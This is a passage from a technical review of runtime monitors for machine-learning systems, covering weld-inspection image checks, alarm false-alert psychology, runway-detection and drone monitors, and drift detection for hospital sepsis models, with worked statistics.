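The argument also depends on a second safeguard. If the inspector stops looking at welds that the model has passed, the model becomes a single point of failure, and one wrong "OK" can put a defective weld into a car. The competition rules treat this as the most serious error and give it more weight on some seams than on others. Timing also matters, because a vehicle that misreads an obstacle for one cycle usually gets another chance, but it may not if it commits to a turn during that cycle. A present-time monitor is therefore still necessary, even if most single errors are harmless.

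### The test on 11,000 images

Kaakai and Raffi tested only the present-time monitor. They set its limits by altering the brightness and blur of weld images to find where the model's performance dropped sharply. Simple rules then check whether a new image is within those limits.

LNE, a French testing and certification body that is also a partner in the research programme, evaluated the rules on 11,000 randomly selected images. It counted an alert as correct if the image had a medium or strong disturbance, and as false if the disturbance was slight or absent.

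| Disturbance | Precision | Recall | False alerts per 100 alerts | Misses per 100 disturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 0.68 | 0.90 | 32 | 10 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 0.68 | 0.96 | 32 | 4 |
| Too dark | 0.79 | 0.99 | 21 | 1 |
| Too bright | 0.75 | 1.00 | 25 | 0 |

The monitor found nearly all badly lit images and most blurred ones, but between a fifth and a third of its alerts were false. Kaakai and Raffi acknowledge that this is too many. They defend the emphasis on recall by citing the danger of passing a defective weld as sound, but LNE did not measure that. It scored alerts by the level of disturbance in the image, so an alert on a dark image counted as correct even if the model had classified the weld correctly, while one on a slightly blurred image counted as false even if the blur had caused the model to misclassify the weld.

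In 2023 the near-past and near-future monitors were still in development. Kaakai and Raffi said later papers would report results, but none appear to have followed. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), from a different group, is the closest work to the near-future monitor. It proposes forecasting a safety metric, the measure that determines whether the whole system meets a safety requirement. The forecast uses the learned component's past outputs and conditions such as the weather or the paths of nearby vehicles. This addresses a weakness of the brightness check, since an image can fall outside the permitted range without making the system less safe.

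### Why rare problems produce mostly false alerts

LNE's precision figures would not hold on a production line where disturbed images are rarer than in the test. If $\pi$ is the share of abnormal images, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

If a detector has a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one image in 1,000 on the line is abnormal, then a million images will include 1,000 abnormal ones, of which 990 will trigger an alert. Of the 999,000 normal images, 1%, or 9,990, will also trigger one. Only 990 of the 10,980 alerts, about 9%, will be correct.

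Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%. To make half of the alerts correct, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%.

Kaakai and Raffi do not report how many of the 11,000 images had a disturbance, so readers cannot calculate the monitor's false-alarm rate from their figures. If one image in ten was too dark, a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.99 imply a false-alarm rate of about 2.9%. If only one image in 1,000 were too dark, the same recall and false-alarm rate would mean that only about 3% of alerts were correct.

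In a factory, abnormal images often come in runs, because a fault such as a broken lamp affects every photograph until somebody fixes it. Nearly all the alerts during a run are correct, while nearly all those in the rest of the month are false. The near-past monitor could help by alerting the inspector only when several images in a short period are out of range. It would then respond late or not at all to a single blurred photograph, which matters if that photograph shows a defective weld.

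### What false alarms do to the people who receive them

Psychologists who study alarms distinguish two ways of depending on them. Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance means taking no action when there is no alert. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in the technical report *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, which led to a journal article a year later. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read and required mental arithmetic. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in 40 of them. One group worked unaided. The other three groups had voice alerts of varying quality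 and knew in advance which kind of error, if any, their alert would make.

| Aid | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed events | Students' sensitivity (d′) | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Sensitivity measures how well the students told real events from normal readings. The aid prone to false alarms detected every event, but the students who had it showed lower sensitivity than those with no aid. Even when its alert was correct, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 seconds in the miss-prone group. They agreed with 93% of the correct alerts and 35% of the false ones, which suggests they usually checked the gauge before deciding.

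When the aid prone to false alarms was silent, the gauge was always normal, so students could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick. They still tracked clearly worse in those periods than students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the aid altogether. Misses had a narrower effect, since students with the miss-prone aid still responded quickly to alerts and, by watching the gauge themselves, caught about 95% of the events the aid had missed.

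Each group had only about eight students, and the difference in tracking between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant. But the conditions were mild in one respect, because 40 of the false-alarm-prone aid's 72 alerts were correct. That is a precision of 56%, far above the 9% calculated for the weld line.

Another experiment from the same university seems to contradict this. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots do a tracking task while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. Twelve pilots used an alert with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another twelve used one with four false alarms for every miss. The second group detected conflicts much better, with a sensitivity of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and tracked slightly better.

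The alert counts help to reconcile the two results. In the basic on-off version, lowering the threshold raised the alert's recall from 78% to 91%, while its precision fell only from 78% to 72%. The pilots got many more correct warnings and still had good reason to believe them, because more than half of the aircraft were on a collision course. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large improvement. They warn against expecting it where real events are rare, and that warning applies to a weld line with one abnormal image in 1,000.

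### Alarms with more than two levels

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz suggested a remedy, the likelihood alarm, which indicates how probable a real problem is. In a simple version, green means normal, yellow means a possible problem and red means a probable one. An operator can then respond to every red signal and to few of the yellow ones. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the 1988 study found that such alarms improved performance on the monitored task when a second task, tracking, was difficult, but had no effect on the tracking.

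Wickens and Colcombe did not find the same benefit. Their 24 pilots used both an on-off alert and a three-level one, which added an intermediate warning for aircraft that would pass close to the distance limit. The extra level did not generally make the pilots more accurate, and in the first experiment it made their tracking worse. The 1988 study had found an advantage when tracking was difficult. In that condition, Wickens and Colcombe's three-level alert slowed responses in the first experiment and reduced accuracy in the second.

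Graded alarms did better in a simulated chemical plant. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, asked 44 students to decide whether to repair containers while also calculating orders for chemicals. Out of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. All three alarm systems raised 68 alerts, of which 43% were correct, but they presented them differently:

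- With the plain red alarm, students responded to 38 of the 68 alerts.
- With yellow and red, they responded to all 16 red alerts and 12 of the 52 yellow ones. The precision was 88% for red and 29% for yellow.
- With yellow, amber and red, they responded to all 16 red alerts, 12 of the 18 amber ones and one of the 34 yellow ones. The precision was 88%, 50% and 18%.

Students with graded alarms made fewer wrong decisions, and those with the most levels made the fewest. The improvement came from avoiding unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers left unrepaired did not differ significantly between the systems. In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, which showed the same pattern of responses, people responded to about 70% of plain alarms. When the alarm was graded, they responded to 99% of red alerts and 31% of yellow warnings.

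The reason can be seen in the response counts. The students had no information besides the alarm, so the alerts they ignored should have contained the usual share of faulty containers. On that assumption, unnecessary repairs would fall from about 22 with the plain alarm to 10 and 9 with the graded ones, but missed faults would fall only from about 14 to 12 and 10. This is because people have good reason to ignore an alert when the light is yellow, and some of the alerts they ignore are real.

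Wiczorek and colleagues also noticed that students whose alarm had the most levels treated yellow almost like green. Perhaps a plain alarm with a stricter threshold would have worked as well. A single alarm combining the red and amber alerts would have sounded 34 times with a precision of about 68%, and students who responded every time would have missed only about seven faulty containers.

*Do we really need more stages?* found that both a four-stage alarm and a plain alarm with a strict threshold helped people tell real problems from false ones better than a plain alarm with a loose threshold did. The strict plain alarm missed the most events on its own, but people responded to more of its alerts, so person and machine together missed the fewest.

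It is unclear whether stricter limits would help at Renault. Unlike the students in the chemical plant, the inspector can check an alert against the photographs, but a photograph too dark for the model may also be hard for a person to judge. LNE tested the monitor without an inspector, so its figures do not show how many alerts an inspector would act on.

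## Camera-guided aircraft landing: what an alert does and does not say

LNE's test at Renault scored alerts by how disturbed a photograph was, without checking whether the model had misclassified the weld. Research on camera-guided landing treats these as separate matters. In a vision-based landing system, a neural network finds the runway in an image from the aircraft's camera, and software works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three questions that a monitor can answer during the approach:

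- whether the aircraft is outside its operational design domain
- whether the image is unlike the training data
- whether the model's output is wrong

### Three monitors for one runway image

The design-domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), no more than 4 degrees to either side, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. Roll, pitch and yaw also have limits. A real aircraft would get these values from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, so this monitor works without the image. The design domain also requires clear daylight and no fog, but the monitor could not check these conditions because the dataset has no weather records.

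The OOD monitor uses only the image. It computes the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the grey levels are) and amount of edges. For each property, Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to the values found in the training images and cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four values falls in the cut-off range. They adapted the monitor from one that Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*.

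The error monitor examines what the model did with the image. Dario and colleagues call it an out-of-model-scope monitor, because a model's scope is the set of inputs on which its output is correct. They recorded the numbers in the model's last layer for every correct runway detection in the training images, grouped similar ones and drew the smallest box that would hold each group. The monitor rejects any new detection whose numbers fall outside every box.

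Under this scheme, the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores count as error monitors, although researchers usually publish them as OOD detectors. All three use the model's own logits or features, which depend on both the image and how the model processes it, so we cannot tell from an abnormal value which of the two caused it. The autoencoder in the braking simulation scores the image without using the distance network, so it would count as an OOD monitor.

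### Results on 79 new runways

The images come from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches. Its 12,212 training images are synthetic views made with Google Earth Studio. Dario and colleagues removed the 36% that were outside the design domain. They trained a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted the model as wrong if it missed the runway, marked something else as a runway, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the true one. It was wrong on 20% of the test images.

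The percentages below follow from their published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Model errors caught | Rejected images on which the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Error | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

The OOD alert carried almost no information about whether the model's output was correct. The model was wrong on 21% of the images that the OOD monitor rejected and on 20% of those it accepted. The error monitor was more selective, but most of its rejections were still mistaken. Together the monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41%.

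Dario and colleagues point out that the gain from using the monitors together is nearly the sum of their separate gains, and they take this as evidence that the monitors address different threats. This evidence is weak, because monitors that rejected images at random would also overlap little. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

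The OOD monitor was much more useful on damaged images. Dario and colleagues added excess brightness, two types of blur, fog and noise to the test images, each at three strengths. With the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images, and the OOD monitor rejected all of them. The error monitor missed 94% of these errors, probably because it checks only the model's detections and has nothing to reject when the model detects no runway.

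In the densest fog, the OOD monitor rejected 95% of the images, although the model had found the runway correctly in 70% of those. With medium-strength frosted-glass blur, the model's error rate almost doubled to 39%, but the monitor rejected no more images than it did without blur.

### The case for counting errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor is meant to stop wrong outputs, so tests should measure how many it catches. They consider detecting unfamiliar inputs a poor substitute, partly because nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. When they brightened a set of photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and any of the steps could mark the boundary. By contrast, comparing the classifier's output with a photograph's label gives a definite answer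 about whether the output is wrong.

Even a sharp boundary would not solve the problem, because models make mistakes on familiar inputs and are often right about unfamiliar ones. To measure the effect, Guérin and colleagues tested two networks on normal images combined with each of 27 sets of unfamiliar ones, for a total of 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, were degraded, or contained small changes designed to fool a network. Since the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector.

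When the images contained new classes of object, this perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. It missed a larger share when the images were degraded or altered to cause errors, and it also rejected many correct outputs.

These figures depend on how many of the inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose a model is right on 95% of familiar images and always wrong on images of new classes. If half of 10,000 images show new classes, the model makes 5,000 errors on those and 250 on the familiar ones, so a perfect OOD detector misses about 5% of all errors. If only 100 of the 10,000 show new classes, the model makes 100 errors on those and 495 on the familiar ones, and the same detector misses 83%. On a normal flight, where unfamiliar images should be rare, a detector could miss a much larger share of errors than in the experiments.

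Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the test. The box method, which Dario and colleagues later used for runways, caught the largest share of errors but was not notably better than the others at catching unfamiliar images.

### Checking the output against the runway's shape

An error monitor can also use knowledge from outside the model. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, rely on the fact that the true positions of a runway's corners are known. Their network marks the four corners in the image and gives a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each of the eight coordinates. Software then finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit the marks best and calculates where the corners should appear from there. With $r_i$ for the remaining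 difference in each coordinate, the test statistic is essentially

$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

A large $q$ means that no possible aircraft position agrees well with the marks. The method is adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to find faulty signals.

The eight coordinates are used to estimate six unknowns, the aircraft's position and orientation, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. If the network's errors match its stated standard deviations, the probability that $q$ exceeds a threshold $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$, so a threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 images. But the network was slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, the same threshold would give about eight false alarms in 1,000.

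In one of their examples, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones, so $q$ became large and the prediction failed the check. When they introduced the same error into their other test predictions, the statistic clearly separated the altered predictions from the originals. They did not test other errors in this way, and they acknowledge that the method can miss some. For example, if all four predicted corners shift to the left together, the prediction passes the check because the corners fit an aircraft slightly further to the right.

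### Why an unfamiliar image can still matter

During a landing nobody has the labelled answer, so an error monitor must estimate whether the output is wrong, often from the model's own numbers. Those numbers are least reliable on unfamiliar images. Even Valentin and colleagues' geometric check depends on them, because it uses the network's stated standard deviations. An unfamiliar image is a reason to doubt the confidence figure, even if the estimated runway position is correct.

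Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, as valid only for the conditions it specifies. If a camera finds the runway in fog it was not tested in, the landing may go well, but there is no evidence that the next one in such fog will.

Conditions can also get worse during an approach. In the noise test, the model's error rate rose from 32% at the lowest noise level to 82% at the highest. The OOD monitor rejected nearly every image even at the lowest level, where the model was still right about two-thirds of the time. Most of those rejections were false alarms if only the model's errors count, but a pilot would want to be warned that the camera is starting to fail.

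*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) supports keeping both aims by proving that the best rule for rejecting outputs has to balance catching errors against separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Existing OOD methods produce only a single score. Guérin, Delmas and their colleague Guiochet co-authored the 2026 landing study, which keeps the OOD monitor as a precaution.

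*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging an unfamiliar input by its effect on the whole system, such as how well a drone lands. This is also a criticism of error counts. A slightly misplaced runway box may do little harm five kilometres from the runway and a great deal at 150 metres, but Dario and colleagues count each as one error.

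### Four combinations of image and output

The table assumes an OOD detector that works perfectly.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | On a clear day, the model marks an ordinary runway correctly. No OOD alert. | On a clear day, the model places the far end of an ordinary runway 184 metres too close. No OOD alert. |
| Unfamiliar image | In fog, the model still finds the runway. OOD alert. | The camera image is full of noise, and the model misses the runway. OOD alert. |

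The model can get the runway position wrong even when the image is familiar, and a pilot may then take the absence of an alert as confirmation of that position. This is the most dangerous misreading, because nothing prompts the pilot to check. In the ordinary runway images, 80% of the model's errors came without an OOD alert. A long series of good landings without alerts encourages the same mistake, since the pilot may come to believe that the monitor checks the model's outputs, which it does not.

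An alert can lead the pilot to abandon a good approach if the image is unfamiliar but the system's output is correct. If this happens often, the pilot may ignore the alert when the output is wrong.

### Three different claims

An "unfamiliar image" alert describes the camera input. It gives the pilot reason to check what has changed and to be careful with the model's confidence, but it does not mean that the model has misplaced the runway.

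"Low confidence" describes the model and does not mean that the image is unfamiliar, since ordinary images can be ambiguous. Designers can try to make it mean "unfamiliar" by training the model to give low confidence on a collection of strange images. When Li and colleagues did this, the model's accuracy on images with changed conditions fell by more than 10%.

"Output probably wrong" is the strongest claim and needs evidence from tests that count errors. Taken literally, it also means that more than half of the flagged outputs are wrong. On the ordinary runway images, even the error monitor's alerts were for wrong outputs only 38% of the time, so that wording would have been false for most of them. The alerts could accurately have read "Output not verified".

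An alert from the design-domain monitor needs its own wording, such as "outside approach limits", because the pilot can respond by correcting the flight path. Fog could trigger this alert on an aircraft with a weather sensor, but only an alert about an unfamiliar image on an aircraft without one. These distinctions also matter in medicine, where doctors can misread alert wording and hospitals have to separate harmful shifts in their data from harmless ones.

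### The German Aerospace Center's safe operation monitor

Torens and colleagues built their monitor for air taxis, which must not land while people are on the landing pad. A camera under a drone filmed mannequins on an airfield, and a neural network looked for people in the images. The design domain covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The team deliberately broke these limits on six of the twelve flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

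In a labelled sample of 587 images from all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the design domain, the figures rose to 87% and 96%. Leaving the domain predicted errors much better here than in the runway study, perhaps because the flights exceeded the limits by so much. But the network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside the domain, so the absence of an alert did not prove that the landing pad was empty.

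On the last flight, Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The edge measure stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 on the comparison flights, while brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The researchers do not report how many mannequins the network missed through the tape, so the test supports an alert for an unfamiliar image but cannot show how often the network's output was wrong.

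The display planned by Torens and colleagues separates some of these claims. When the monitor filters out images, a warning light comes on, and a counter shows how many it has filtered in total and in the last 30 seconds. The network processes up to 15 images a second, so a brief disturbance might add a few images to the 30-second count and a lasting one up to 450. The pilot always sees the camera image and can look for people in it, although it comes through the same lens as the network's images. If the system suppresses the network's output, the boxes around detected people disappear, and a pilot who overlooks the warning light could mistake an unchecked landing pad for an empty one. Torens and colleagues report no tests of the display with pilots.

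## Hospital prediction models: detecting deterioration over weeks

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses reported that it was raising too many. Epic, a maker of electronic health records, had supplied the model to hundreds of US hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) dates the pause to between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

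So the people who received the alerts noticed the change themselves. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) identify dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives, as a major cause of malfunction. They note that clinicians are generally responsible for spotting and reporting such problems, and ask whether clinicians are prepared to do so.

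Wong and colleagues counted the model's alerts in 24 hospitals across four health systems, including Michigan's, with at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case. Each row gives daily figures for the week that began on that day.

| Days since first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
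| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many patients at low risk of sepsis. If none of the patients who left had alerts, the 953 alerts in the first row would have been spread over 6,634 patients, and the share would have risen to 14% without any additional alerts. The rest of the rise came from an increase in alerts, which reached 43% more per day by the fourth week.

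Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether those alerts were wrong. The remaining patients were sicker on average, and more than a quarter of those hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so a model that worked properly would be expected to issue somewhat more alerts. Even correct alerts may have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to them around bacterial sepsis. The model was also already weak. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) cites an evaluation at a large academic centre in which the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

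### Why falling accuracy is hard to see

To tell whether a model has become less accurate, a hospital needs data on patient outcomes, which accumulate slowly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) describes another sepsis model, tested on 31,951 hospitalisations, of which only 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. The model's recall was 62%, and it raised about six false alerts for every correct one. A hospital checking whether recall was still 62% would need about 3,000 hospitalisations to collect 100 sepsis cases, and that sample would estimate recall only to within about ten percentage points.

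Treatment also makes alerts harder to evaluate, and it can make a model that works well appear to get worse. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks false afterwards.

The model's inputs are available immediately, but a change in them may not affect the model's accuracy. A shift in the patient population is harmful if it makes the model less accurate, and harmless if accuracy stays about the same. Similarly, an unfamiliar runway image did not necessarily mean a wrong runway position, but here the distinction applies to a whole population.

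*The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives an example of a harmful shift. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so a model may learn to treat the order as a warning sign. If the hospital then adopts a policy of testing more patients, the model will overestimate the risk for those who are tested but not suspected of having sepsis.

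Other shifts do less damage than their size suggests. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and wrongly flagged seven more of the 89 who did not. This loss is real but gradual, so a hospital could easily miss it for years.

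Statisticians have proposed several tests for this problem. They differ mainly in how much they need to know about what happened to the patients.

### KS(conf): comparing batches of confidence values

The simplest of these methods uses no outcomes. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018) compares a batch of recent confidence values with a reference batch collected while the model was known to be working under its intended conditions. Sun and Lampert developed the method for image classifiers, but it needs only one number per case, so a hospital could run it on risk scores.

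Each new value first becomes a rank $u$, the share of reference values that lie at or below it. Like conformal p-values, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed. With the $m$ ranks of a batch sorted from low to high, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest departure from an even spread:

$$D = \max_{k}\,\max\left(\frac{k}{m} - u_k,\;\; u_k - \frac{k-1}{m}\right)$$

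Take a batch of five patients whose scores have drifted downwards:

| $k$ | Rank $u_k$ | Share of batch so far, $k/m$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Here $D$ is 0.45, because 80% of the batch lies in a range that held only 35% of the reference values. The detector raises an alert when

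$$D > \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of normal batches on which the designer will accept a false alarm. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the threshold for five patients is about 0.73, so even this large gap could be chance. The same gap would trigger an alert in a batch of 14.

The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many patients. The threshold is 0.16 for a batch of 100 and 0.05 for a batch of 1,000. A hospital that scores 50 new patients a day fills the first batch in two days and the second in 20, so it has to choose between testing early, which detects only large changes, and testing later, which also detects small ones.

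The figures from the 24 hospitals give a rough idea of how quickly a detector could raise an alert. Between the first row of the table and the week beginning on day 14, the share of patients above the alert limit rose by almost 6 percentage points. A gap of that size reaches the threshold in a batch of about 800 patients, and the 11-point gap a week later reaches it in about 200. A large hospital might have received an alert before the nurses complained. But patients stay for several days and their scores are similar from one day to the next, so a fair test would count each patient once.

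Sun and Lampert tested KS(conf) on five image networks, using 50,000 ordinary photographs as the reference. Across 10,000 random batches of normal images, the rate of false alarms stayed close to the chosen rate. They then ran the networks on images of animals from ten classes missing from the training data and on frames from videos. With batches of 1,000 and $\alpha = 0.01$, the method detected the change every time.

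An alert based on average confidence did much worse. When the unfamiliar animals were bobcats, the networks became more confident than usual, so an alert that required average confidence to fall below a limit never triggered. KS(conf) reacts to a change in either direction, but it still missed some changes, such as faint sensor noise that barely affected the confidence values of two networks.

Sun and Lampert also show the operator a few examples with the alert, because a shift in a distribution may not be obvious from looking at the cases. They draw these examples from the range of scores that now contains unusually many cases. Showing the cases with the lowest confidence instead sometimes worked well, but for bobcats and blue whales it was worse than choosing at random.

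One unusual patient in a batch of 100 can change $D$ by at most 0.01, so a one-off drop has little effect. Several accident victims arriving together could change it much more, and the test would then detect a change that is gone by the next batch. Only a series of alerts would suggest continuous deterioration.

KS(conf) has two serious limits in a hospital. It cannot distinguish a harmful shift from a harmless one, so it would have raised an alert in spring 2020 whether the sepsis model was failing or scoring sicker patients. It also cannot detect a model that becomes wrong while its confidence scores stay the same. If a new treatment prevents sepsis in patients whose readings look the same as before, neither the scores nor $D$ will change.

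### D3M: looking for disagreement between models

In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to remove the first of these limits, still without using outcomes. Their method, D3M, uses the fact that many slightly different models fit the same training data about equally well. If these models also agree about the new patients, the training data probably determined the answer for such cases. If they disagree, most of them must be wrong about some patients, and the deployed model may be one of them.

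Training many full models would be expensive, so D3M trains one network whose last layer holds a probability distribution instead of fixed weights. Each draw from that distribution gives an alternative set of predictions. For a batch of $m$ patients, D3M makes $K$ draws and records the largest share of patients on which any draw departs from the main prediction:

$$\phi = \max_{k \le K}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\}$$

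Here $\bar{y}_i$ is the model's own prediction for patient $i$ and $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ is the prediction in draw $k$. If three draws differ from the model on one, two and four patients out of 20, $\phi$ is 20%. Before deployment, D3M repeats this on many batches of familiar patients to measure how large $\phi$ normally gets. It raises an alert when $\phi$ for a new batch exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of those values. Once those values have been computed, the hospital no longer needs the training data, which helps where privacy rules restrict the storage of patient records.

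Nguyen and colleagues first measured how often D3M detected shifts known to reduce accuracy, allowing false alarms on up to 10% of normal batches. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, needs the training data and further training during deployment.

| Shift | Method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
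| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Newly collected photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Lymph-node slides from other hospitals | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

On the heart patients, D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases. Nguyen and colleagues say D3M catches up with the best methods at 100 to 200 cases. They do not report a delay in days, but a hospital with 50 suitable patients a day would need two days to collect a batch of 100.

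The more relevant test used GEMINI, a large collection of records from general internal medicine. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then monitored it with D3M over successive six-month periods that included the pandemic. The patients changed but the model's accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alerts, fewer than the methods it was compared with. In a second test, the model was trained only on adults aged 18 to 52 and then given growing numbers of older patients. Its accuracy clearly dropped, and D3M detected the change.

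The evidence that D3M can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones comes mostly from the test over time. The age test adds less, because every competing method also raised an alert in it. The mathematical guarantee applies to an idealised version of D3M that searches all the models that fit the training data well. The practical version samples from a wider set, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge departs from the theory.

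Like KS(conf), D3M evaluates each batch separately, so the operator has to compare batches to see whether a problem persists. One unusual patient in a batch of 50 can raise $\phi$ by at most two percentage points, so a one-off drop usually doesn't trigger an alert.

Disagreement between D3M's draws indicates uncertainty, but a model can be wrong without being uncertain. The draws share the same features and differ only in the last layer, so if those features miss whatever distinguishes the new patients, every draw will make the same confident mistake. D3M also can't detect a change in what happens to patients whose records look the same, because it monitors without outcome data.

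Repeated testing is another problem for both methods. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate per batch, run every day on a new batch of patients, has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A hospital can lower the rate per batch, but then it has to decide in advance how long the monitoring will last.

### Testing by betting

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid that decision. Their monitor does need true outcomes, and it converts each one into a loss $z$ between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The hospital sets a tolerated average loss $\varepsilon$. As in the braking system's martingale, a gambler starts with a stake of 1, this time betting that the true average is higher. After $t$ patients, the gambler's money is

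$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

The number $\lambda_i$ sets the size of each bet. It may depend only on earlier patients, and it must be at least 0 and below $1/\varepsilon$, so that the money never becomes negative. The monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$.

With a tolerated error rate of 10% and $\lambda = 1$, each wrong prediction multiplies the gambler's money by 1.9 and each correct one by 0.9. The game is fair if the model is wrong exactly 10% of the time, since $0.1 \times 1.9 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1$, and the gambler loses money on average if the model is wrong less often.

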